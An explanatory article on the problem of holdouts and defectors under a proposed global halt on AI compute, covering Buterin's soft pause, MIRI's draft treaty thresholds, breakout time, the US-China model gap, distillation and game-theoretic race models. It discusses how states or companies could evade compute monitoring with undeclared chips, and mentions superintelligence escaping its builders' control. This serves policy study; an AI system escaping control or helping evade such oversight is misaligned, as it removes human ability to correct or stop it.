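# Holdouts and defection from a global halt on AI compute

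## What a global compute halt is, and who might stay out of it

A global compute halt is a coordinated shutdown or tight restriction of large-scale AI hardware across many countries. "Compute" means computing power, and the hardware is mostly specialised chips in data centres that companies use to build and run AI systems. Advocates of a halt want to prevent or at least delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some also see a halt as an emergency measure for use if an existing system starts to do something dangerous.

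No global halt on AI compute exists as of December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, places the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

Under all of the proposals, a halt stops only the states and companies that take part in it, and anyone else can go on building. How serious this problem is depends largely on who stays out, how much hardware they have, and whether the participants notice.

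### Why hardware is the place to stop

AI development needs algorithms, data and chips. Algorithms and data are information, which is easy to copy. A finished model is also easy to copy because it is a file. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up a trained network) at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Chips, however, are physical and expensive, and a frontier developer needs a great many of them at once.

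A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run, the long computation that turns raw data into a working model, is the number of FLOP it takes. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to repeat the Grok 4 run. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a month, or two months at half speed, which is more realistic.

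Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert their computing power into H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100. This unit measures the capacity to do computational work, while FLOP measure the amount of work. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running.

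Barnett notes that most of that capacity is in relatively few large data centres, and the largest are hard to overlook. The top entry in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a complex at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $35 billion. By September 2026, Epoch AI had catalogued 86 sites from satellite images and permit records. Its *AI data centers* estimates that these held 44% of the world's AI compute. A government that can also demand sales records from the chipmakers should find a good deal more of it.

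The concentration of compute makes a halt feasible, but it also means that a single site outside the halt can matter. The largest data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months. In theory, a site as large as the May 2026 one could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight days while running at half its peak speed.

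### An emergency brake and a standing treaty

Two proposals recur in the debate about holdouts, and they share a target but little else. The shorter halt is the "soft pause" that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He wanted the world to be able to cut available compute by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity more time to prepare. Until then, the capability would go unused and developers would hardly notice it.

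Buterin preferred to make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does, and proposed the hardware pause in case something more "muscular" proved necessary. The pause would apply to industrial-scale hardware, not consumer devices. In the most advanced version, chips would stop unless they received a fresh authorisation every week, and no one could authorise a single device without authorising all of them. This addresses his concern that governments would be tempted to exempt their own militaries from a shutdown that rested on law alone. He also called the pause a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

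The longer proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains the draft and a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, each with a veto. The restrictions would last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. The draft seeks to cover every country because a narrower halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain perhaps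 a couple of years before someone else did.

The MIRI draft centers on two compute thresholds for training runs. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the code and data beforehand, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, because many of them already exceed the 10^24 threshold and their owners could otherwise keep improving them.

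A government that signed the draft would be banning training runs that its leading AI companies now do routinely. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted maximum. The first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

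Enforcing a limit on training runs depends on knowing where the chips are, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore do a training run just large enough to require approval, but a run large enough to be forbidden would be impractical.

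A fixed compute limit restricts capability less over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Estimates collected by Barnett put the reduction at between 3 and 60 times per year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years at the slow end of the range, or a little over one year at the fast end. The MIRI draft therefore restricts hardware and also research into more efficient AI methods, and it lets its technical body lower the thresholds. The draft describes its specific numbers as best guesses.

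### Stopping training, or stopping the chips

The two proposals also restrict different things. The MIRI draft targets the training of new models. Companies could keep running their existing models, so a service such as ChatGPT would stay online. Buterin's pause would cut the supply of computing power, whatever the chips are used for.

The distinction matters because training needs far more hardware than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, Barnett writes, and then run on only a few. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training therefore have to watch only large clusters. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, they would have to control every small cluster able to run it, which may be prohibitively hard. Barnett counts models that can do much of the work of AI research as dangerous in this sense. Permission to keep using old models thus assumes that none of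 them is this dangerous, and that assumption becomes harder to defend with each new generation. As a fallback, both Barnett and the MIRI draft would require owners to power off any chips whose activity no one can verify.

How much a holdout could gain depends on the kind of halt. Under a ban on training, everyone keeps today's AI, and the holdout's advantage is that its models keep improving. Under a full shutdown, it would also have AI services that nobody else could offer, and AI labour for its own research and industry from the first day. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A full shutdown would stop both uses, while a training ban would still let OpenAI serve its users.

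The milder halt is easier to join, but it leaves countries with the means to break it. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a defector needs, from the start of its breach, to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout could be quick while the chips still exist, and that it might take a country a decade or more if the world had dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them. They accepted the shorter time to keep the benefits of existing AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that breakout time shrinks as a pause goes on. In his model of a pause between the United States and China, laboratories stop improving their models but the stock of chips keeps growing, so both sides become able to cheat faster. The MIRI draft partly addresses this with a clause that lets its council cap yearly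 chip production.

### Four ways of not complying

A holdout is a state or company that never joins the halt and keeps running its AI chips. Treaty lawyers call a state that has joined an agreement a party and any other state a non-party. Many non-parties would not be significant holdouts, because they own few AI chips. A non-party can even be a reliable participant. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its contested status complicates any signature. But it already accepts inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel, however, stayed outside the nuclear treaty and built nuclear weapons.

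Other states may join and later leave openly, which at least alerts the remaining parties. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. The MIRI draft allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put a country's supreme interests at risk, but the departing state must spend those months giving up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disabling them. A government leaving to build superintelligence has little reason to comply. If it doesn't, it becomes a defector (a state or company that joined the halt and breaks it), and it starts with whatever chips and trained staff it had as a member.

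A secret defector stays in the agreement and attends the meetings while training a forbidden model on chips it never declared, or on declared chips whose work it misreports. The other members don't know this, so they go on restraining themselves. Barnett warns that states which expect a ban might stockpile chips in advance, and that they may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Suspicion can do damage even without defection. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft does not rely on voluntary declarations.

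The remaining case is evasion, in which a company breaks the halt inside a country whose government keeps it. Evasion deserves separate treatment because companies, rather than governments, own most of the hardware. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The MIRI draft makes each state answerable for every entity in its jurisdiction, and a government that wants to enforce the rules at home can use its police, courts and financial records. But some governments won't want to. If officials look away while a national champion keeps training, the state is defecting too, and a rival abroad may be unable to tell this from evasion the government doesn't condone.

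## What a state or company gains by running while others stop

If the leading country stops building better AI and its nearest rival carries on, the rival will probably catch up. How long that takes depends on how far behind the rival is and how fast it can progress alone. Most published estimates account only for how far behind it is. Scher and colleagues allow six months for an American pause, which is about the current gap between American and Chinese models, so they seem to assume that Chinese companies would keep up their speed. Their estimate of a couple of years for a joint pause rests on the same assumption about whoever comes third.

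Estimates from 2026 mostly agree on how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In November the writer Dan Wang gave a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Stanford's AI Index, however, found that the gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

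The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome to exploit. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A government that wants cyberweapons would therefore see a wider gap than one that wants to sell software.

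### Passing the leader

A holdout that has caught up has little reason to stop there. Goldstein and Salib, who think the race is misguided, write in Lawfare that the racing countries expect whoever comes first to gain unassailable military dominance, and whoever comes second to possibly be annihilated if war breaks out.

It is less clear how a better model would lead to military victory. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't. But a halt could give a holdout a much longer lead, and the holdout might be able to use its models to extend it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to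 build its successors. If that continues, the holdout's best model would be better at AI research than any of its staff, and nobody else would have a model as good.

The number of AI workers matters as well as their quality. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute and could therefore run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or in the armed forces. Under a ban on training alone, the United States would keep running its existing models, and China could run far fewer copies of any better model it trained. Under a full shutdown that only China ignored, Chinese chips would run nearly all the world's AI workers, even though Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute added since 2022 at only about 10%.

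The military and economic gains both depend on the AI doing what its owner wants, so a government that expects superintelligence to escape control would see no such gains.

### Customers, researchers and money

Commercial gains would come sooner and would not require superintelligence. A holdout would have the market to itself under a full shutdown, and under a training ban it would gradually win customers from companies whose models had stopped improving.

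The AI market is large. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it sees a potential market of $30 trillion (cited in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf 2026). A company preparing to sell shares has an incentive to give a high estimate, so current revenue is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. If those six firms took a tenth of the two American companies' AI revenue, their own would roughly double.

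MIRI also points out that companies outside the agreement would have no compliance costs and could undercut those inside, who would then lobby their governments not to join. The outsiders would also keep the profits from pushing close to superintelligence without being liable for a catastrophe that killed everyone. Members could ban imports of a holdout's AI services, so that it could sell them only at home and to other non-parties.

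A holdout could attract researchers from countries that stop. Wang says Chinese engineers are drawn to America by higher salaries, more compute and the company of other talented people. A halt would weaken all three attractions in the countries that observed it, and would make some of these people's work illegal there. MIRI expects even a handful of emigrants to help a holdout disproportionately, because few people can advance frontier AI. It proposes making it an offence for citizens of member countries to assist banned research anywhere, and paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away.

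Investors would also look for somewhere else to put their money. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. But frontier AI companies spend heavily on chips, and a holdout that couldn't buy them would have limited use for the money.

### A follower with nobody to copy

We have assumed so far that the follower keeps its old speed, but some of that speed may come from distillation, which means training a model on answers that a stronger model has generated. Distillation costs less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it works only while somebody else has a stronger model.

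On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts are convenient for the people who gave them, since the official's explains why Chinese AI kept improving despite American chip controls and the other protects the developers' reputation. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation. Such documents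 can show that companies distil, but not how good their models would be if they didn't.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that, for a pause, the size of today's gap between American and Chinese models matters less than how it would change if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models. If the United States halted, distillation and espionage would yield nothing new once American companies had nothing new to copy or steal, but smuggled chips would keep working and more researchers might return to China.

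Chinese companies make a substantial part of their progress without copying American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how developers with little compute stay close to the frontier by using that compute more efficiently, as DeepSeek did with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. In *America First*, mtslive notes that techniques pioneered in Chinese laboratories have become central to American models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Companies that can develop such techniques and models would keep advancing without an American model to copy, although they might slow down.

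Suppose the leader stops when a follower is six months behind, meaning that the follower's best model matches the one the leader had six months earlier. At its old pace, the follower catches up in six months. If its pace halves because it has nobody to copy, catching up takes a year. The slowdown makes a bigger difference the longer the pause lasts. After two years, the follower is 18 months ahead if it kept its old pace (24 months of progress minus the six it was behind), but only six months ahead if its pace halved. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, with leads counted in months of progress at the old pace.

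| Follower's pace after the leader stops | Time to draw level | Position after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 3 months | 42 months ahead |
| Unchanged | 6 months | 18 months ahead |
| Half | 12 months | 6 months ahead |
| A quarter | 24 months | Level |

The table includes the top row because the follower's own AI might speed up its research, as Amodei says is already happening at the leading companies. Nobody knows whether this speedup would outweigh the loss of a model to copy.

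The assumption that the follower's pace halves from the first day fits a full shutdown. Under a training ban, the follower can keep distilling the leader's existing models until it catches up, which would take six months. It would slow down only after that, and would be nine months ahead at the end of the two years instead of six.

Recent events give a rough idea of how much a follower loses. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making their models harder to distil. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who say these safeguards are partly why the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. That would halve its pace, but because of lost chips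 rather than harder distillation. A delay at one company is weak evidence for what a whole country would do over several years, so I would treat the half-pace row as an illustration, not a forecast.

### The leader, the runner-up and the small state

The leader is already first, and if it runs while others halt, its lead widens and it no longer has to worry about being overtaken. It is more concerned about stopping while a rival continues. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, while Amodei wants to slow down without losing it.

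A leader that stops can also catch up later if it has more chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, an American company that restarted six months behind would catch up in about seven months, assuming its chips are intact, its staff are still there and the holdout hasn't accelerated in the meantime.

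The runner-up gains most when the leader stops, because it can take first place without outspending anyone. It also has a reason to dislike a halt that binds both. A training ban would leave American companies with the better models and forbid Chinese companies from matching them. Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to mtslive, and they might count a frozen American lead among them. But a runner-up that relies heavily on distilling the leader's models would gain less from running alone than its ranking suggests.

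A small state with few chips has reasons to stay out of a halt even if it has no ambition to build superintelligence. The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and most other countries could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But a small state can still earn money as a refuge for companies and researchers from halted countries, and MIRI worries that member states might secretly move research to such places. By staying out, it also avoids the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to a small economy. A coalition could probably buy such a state's cooperation for much less than China's.

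### How fear can move a state that wants no advantage

A government that doesn't want to dominate anyone still has enough reason to keep its chips running if it believes that a rival might be doing the same and that coming second would be intolerable. Bauschard doubts that a lead in AI would bring domination, but accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

People who want a slowdown make similar reservations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate with China. If China seems determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei, in the essay Lifland is answering, insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Both mean these as precautions, but an official in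 Beijing could read them as evidence that the Americans will restart whenever they feel threatened, and plan to do the same.

A single holdout can also frighten other countries into racing. MIRI expects countries that discover a forbidden project to try to sabotage it. But if they have their own hardware and aren't sure sabotage will work, they may stop trusting the agreement to protect them and join the race, even though they wanted the halt.

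This feels more urgent the sooner a government expects a rival to catch up. A government that expects it in six months has half as long to inspect, negotiate or wait for better intelligence as one that expects it in a year. mtslive notes a tension in the American debate, where the same people sometimes argue both that China copies its progress from American models and that China would overtake the United States if it paused. If copying is the main reason for China's progress, a pause is less dangerous for the United States than the second argument implies. mtslive calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

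## When compliance is rational for two rival states

A holdout gains nothing from a superintelligence that escapes its control. A government deciding whether to comply with a halt therefore has to weigh the benefits of a superintelligence it can control against the risk of catastrophe, and guess what its rival will do.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when each of these considerations matters. The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Two states each choose once whether to halt or run, without seeing the other's choice. The model leaves out third countries, the chance of catching a cheat and the effects of repeated play. It is similar to one in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher.

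### The payoffs

If both states halt, each gets 0. A state gains V if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and loses D if its rival does so. Each state loses L in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The probability of a catastrophe is p if only one state races and q if both do.

| | Rival halts | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 0 | −(1−p)D − pL |
| **Run** | (1−p)V − pL | (1−q)(V−D)/2 − qL |

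A state that races alone gains V if it keeps control, which has probability 1−p, and otherwise loses L. When both states race, each is equally likely to come first, so each state's expected payoff if they avoid catastrophe is the average of V and −D.

### When the rival keeps the halt

Suppose a government is certain that its rival will halt. It gets 0 by halting too, so it should run only if (1−p)V − pL is positive. It therefore keeps the halt if p is greater than V/(V+L).

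Let V be 1 and L be 9, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. The threshold is then 10%. If the government thinks a lone runner has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, it expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 from running, so it runs. At 20%, it expects 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it halts.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. It is 50% if the two are equal, and 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as large. The blog post uses this to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who wrote that mutual deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He would be right only if a government thought extinction was no worse than victory was good. But some people put an enormous value on victory. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that, for an individual leader, superintelligence might mean the difference between dying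 of old age and living more or less forever.

The threshold does not depend on D, the harm of losing the race, because a state that knows its rival has stopped will not lose. It also does not depend on the runner's chance of technical success. If the runner has a one-in-three chance of reaching superintelligence, and nothing happens if it fails, its expected gain and expected loss both shrink to a third, so the result of comparing them is the same.

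The terms of the halt affect the threshold. If a mutual halt is worth G to a state instead of 0, the threshold becomes (V−G)/(V+L). A benefit of 0.2 lowers it from 10% to 8%. If the halt instead leaves the state 0.2 worse off, for example because a full shutdown ends existing AI services, the threshold rises to 12%. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager analyse one source of such a benefit, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

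### When the rival runs

The calculation is different, however, for a state that knows its rival will run. If a second runner adds no danger, so that q equals p, racing affects only who wins if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payoff exceeds that of halting by (1−p)(V+D)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Even a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 90% would do slightly better by racing, because halting would not protect it.

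A second state in the race probably adds danger, because competitors hurry. If V and D are equal, halting becomes the better reply once q exceeds p by more than (1−p)D/L. With D at 1, L at 9 and p at 20%, the gap must exceed about nine percentage points, so halting is better if a two-sided race carries a risk above about 29%. A government that fears its rival more will accept more risk before halting. If it considers the rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, no amount of added risk makes halting better, because a state that halts then suffers the same loss whether the rival succeeds or fails.

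Together, these two comparisons determine what kind of game the states are playing. In the table, V and D are each 1 and L is 9.

| p | q | Running alone | Halting against a runner | Both racing | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | Assurance game |
| 20% | 40% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −3.60 | Halting is dominant |
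| 5% | 30% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −2.70 | Chicken |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by running, whether or not the other does. Both therefore run and get −0.45, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get from a mutual halt. A promise to halt is worth little unless something punishes the state that breaks it.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each state wants to do what the other does. A mutual halt and a mutual race are both stable because neither state gains by switching alone. Both states prefer the halt, but the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

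If p is above the threshold and racing adds enough danger, halting is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state would then stay halted even if it knew its rival was a holdout.

The last row is a game of chicken, in which each state wants to run if the other halts and to halt if the other runs. A holdout that visibly committed to running could therefore keep its rival halted and take the whole prize. So a danger that comes mainly from competition can deter one state from running, but not both.

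Neither state wants a halt if V is larger than D and the danger is very small. Both then prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt, which game theorists call deadlock. With V at 1, D at 0.5 and L at 9, this happens when q is below about 2.7%. A small disaster risk is enough to change such a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always act safely can expect 59 points each, and two who always act unsafely can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Unsafe play is the better choice in every round, but once the overall risk passes about 13%, both players would be better off if both played safely.

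### Whether catastrophe enters the calculation

Published models differ on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the difference comes from how much weight they give to catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a government that values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. It leaves out catastrophe on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a prospective one. In the illustrative model, this amounts to setting L to 0, which raises the threshold to 100%, so no level of danger can make a government halt. Even a government that only partly discounts catastrophe, counting it at a third of its true size because it seems remote, has a threshold of 25% instead of 10%.

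In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include catastrophe and find that either game is possible. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking at most economic and military tasks. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

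The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5−x)(A−B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less than c. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain from accelerating is then 1.6. If c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 2, each will keep the normal pace as long as it trusts the other to do so.

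Abraham and colleagues apply the full cost c as soon as one country accelerates, which is the same as assuming that q equals p. A country therefore never gains by holding back against a rival that has accelerated. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They also consider a game of chicken unrealistic for this technology, but that conclusion depends on assuming that q equals p. In the illustrative model, the game becomes chicken when it is fairly safe for one country to race alone but not for both to race.

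A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds a possible reason to cooperate only after it adds accumulating catastrophic risks such as misuse and loss of control. It starts with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which both do best by sabotaging each other. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse.

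In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium as a choice two states each make between racing and pausing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. They calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to a safe win, before pausing is in a state's interest. Each state's threshold is higher when its rival races than when its rival pauses.

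For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 under their formulas. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure it can win has less reason to take risks.

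The illustrative model is much less encouraging at the same 15% risk, because a state will keep even a trusted halt only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. The results differ because states that pause in Roussel and colleagues' model keep developing superintelligence as safely as they can, and one of them eventually wins. A state can therefore pause without giving up its half-share of the prize. Under a compute halt, nobody wins while the halt lasts, so the lower thresholds from Roussel and colleagues fit a cautious slowdown better than a shutdown.

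Their results also depend on who is ahead. If one state has a clear lead, it may pause because it has time to be careful, while the runner-up races because it sees a chance to overtake. They call this outcome Subversion, and it formalizes the runner-up's temptation to exploit the leader's pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park AI summit in 2023. These are evidence that more people worry about losing control of AI, but they are little evidence of whether a government would count that loss as twice or ten times the value of winning, as the paper's thresholds require. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

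### How much danger a second runner adds

An older group of models covers the effect of competition on safety, which the illustrative model represents as the gap between p and q. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A winner that took 70% of the possible precautions has a 30% chance of causing disaster.

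The teams also feel some enmity towards each other. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't care who wins. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when capability varies between 0 and 2. With that range, luck in capability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
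|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win against many others. Information can also make the race more dangerous, because a leader with a close pursuer knows it has to hurry when every team knows where the others stand, while teams that know nothing, even about themselves, can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

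In this model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution and never cause a disaster. All the danger comes from competition, so p is 0 and only q is positive. If a state expects to run alone and can take its time, the prospect of a reckless race gives it no reason to keep its promise to halt. For a halt to hold without penalties, superintelligence has to be dangerous even when its builder is careful. A secret defector might be less careful, though, because discovery could bring its rival back into the race.

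Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins and add a measure of decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting raises the chance of winning by more. They also find that open information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. When luck plays a larger part, openness makes the race safer, because states with very different capabilities learn of the gap and compete less.

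This matters for inspections, which would tell each side how close the other is. If a halt then collapsed, two states that knew they were nearly level might race more recklessly than two that were guessing. But guessing wrong can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and how the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build more missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The case is good evidence that overestimating a rival can start a build-up, but weaker evidence that it makes states neglect safety.

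In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause the disaster. Both states then spend less on safety, because each state's caution slows only itself but protects both. If a runner-up's AI could likewise escape control in a race to superintelligence, a second state in the race would add danger both by making the first hurry and by building another AI that could escape. That would make halting more attractive to a state whose rival is already racing.

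Whether a lagging state cuts corners on safety depends on how far behind and how hostile it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard with little capability or only moderate hostility tends to wait until it catches up, while a capable and very hostile one will gamble on an unsafe version of the technology. In their model, states also respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it (risk compensation), as drivers might speed up after fitting better brakes.

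Risk compensation can undo a halt. Suppose p is 12% and the threshold is 10%, so two states that trust each other both stay halted. Researchers then find a better way to control AI, which lowers p to 8%. Each state now gains by running, regardless of what the other does, and the world goes from no risk to a risk of at least 8%. Both states would still prefer a mutual halt unless p fell further, but neither has a selfish reason to keep to it.

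### Whether a halt can do without heavy enforcement

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the strongest claim for voluntary compliance. Advocates of an American race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that on these assumptions a race would be self-defeating.

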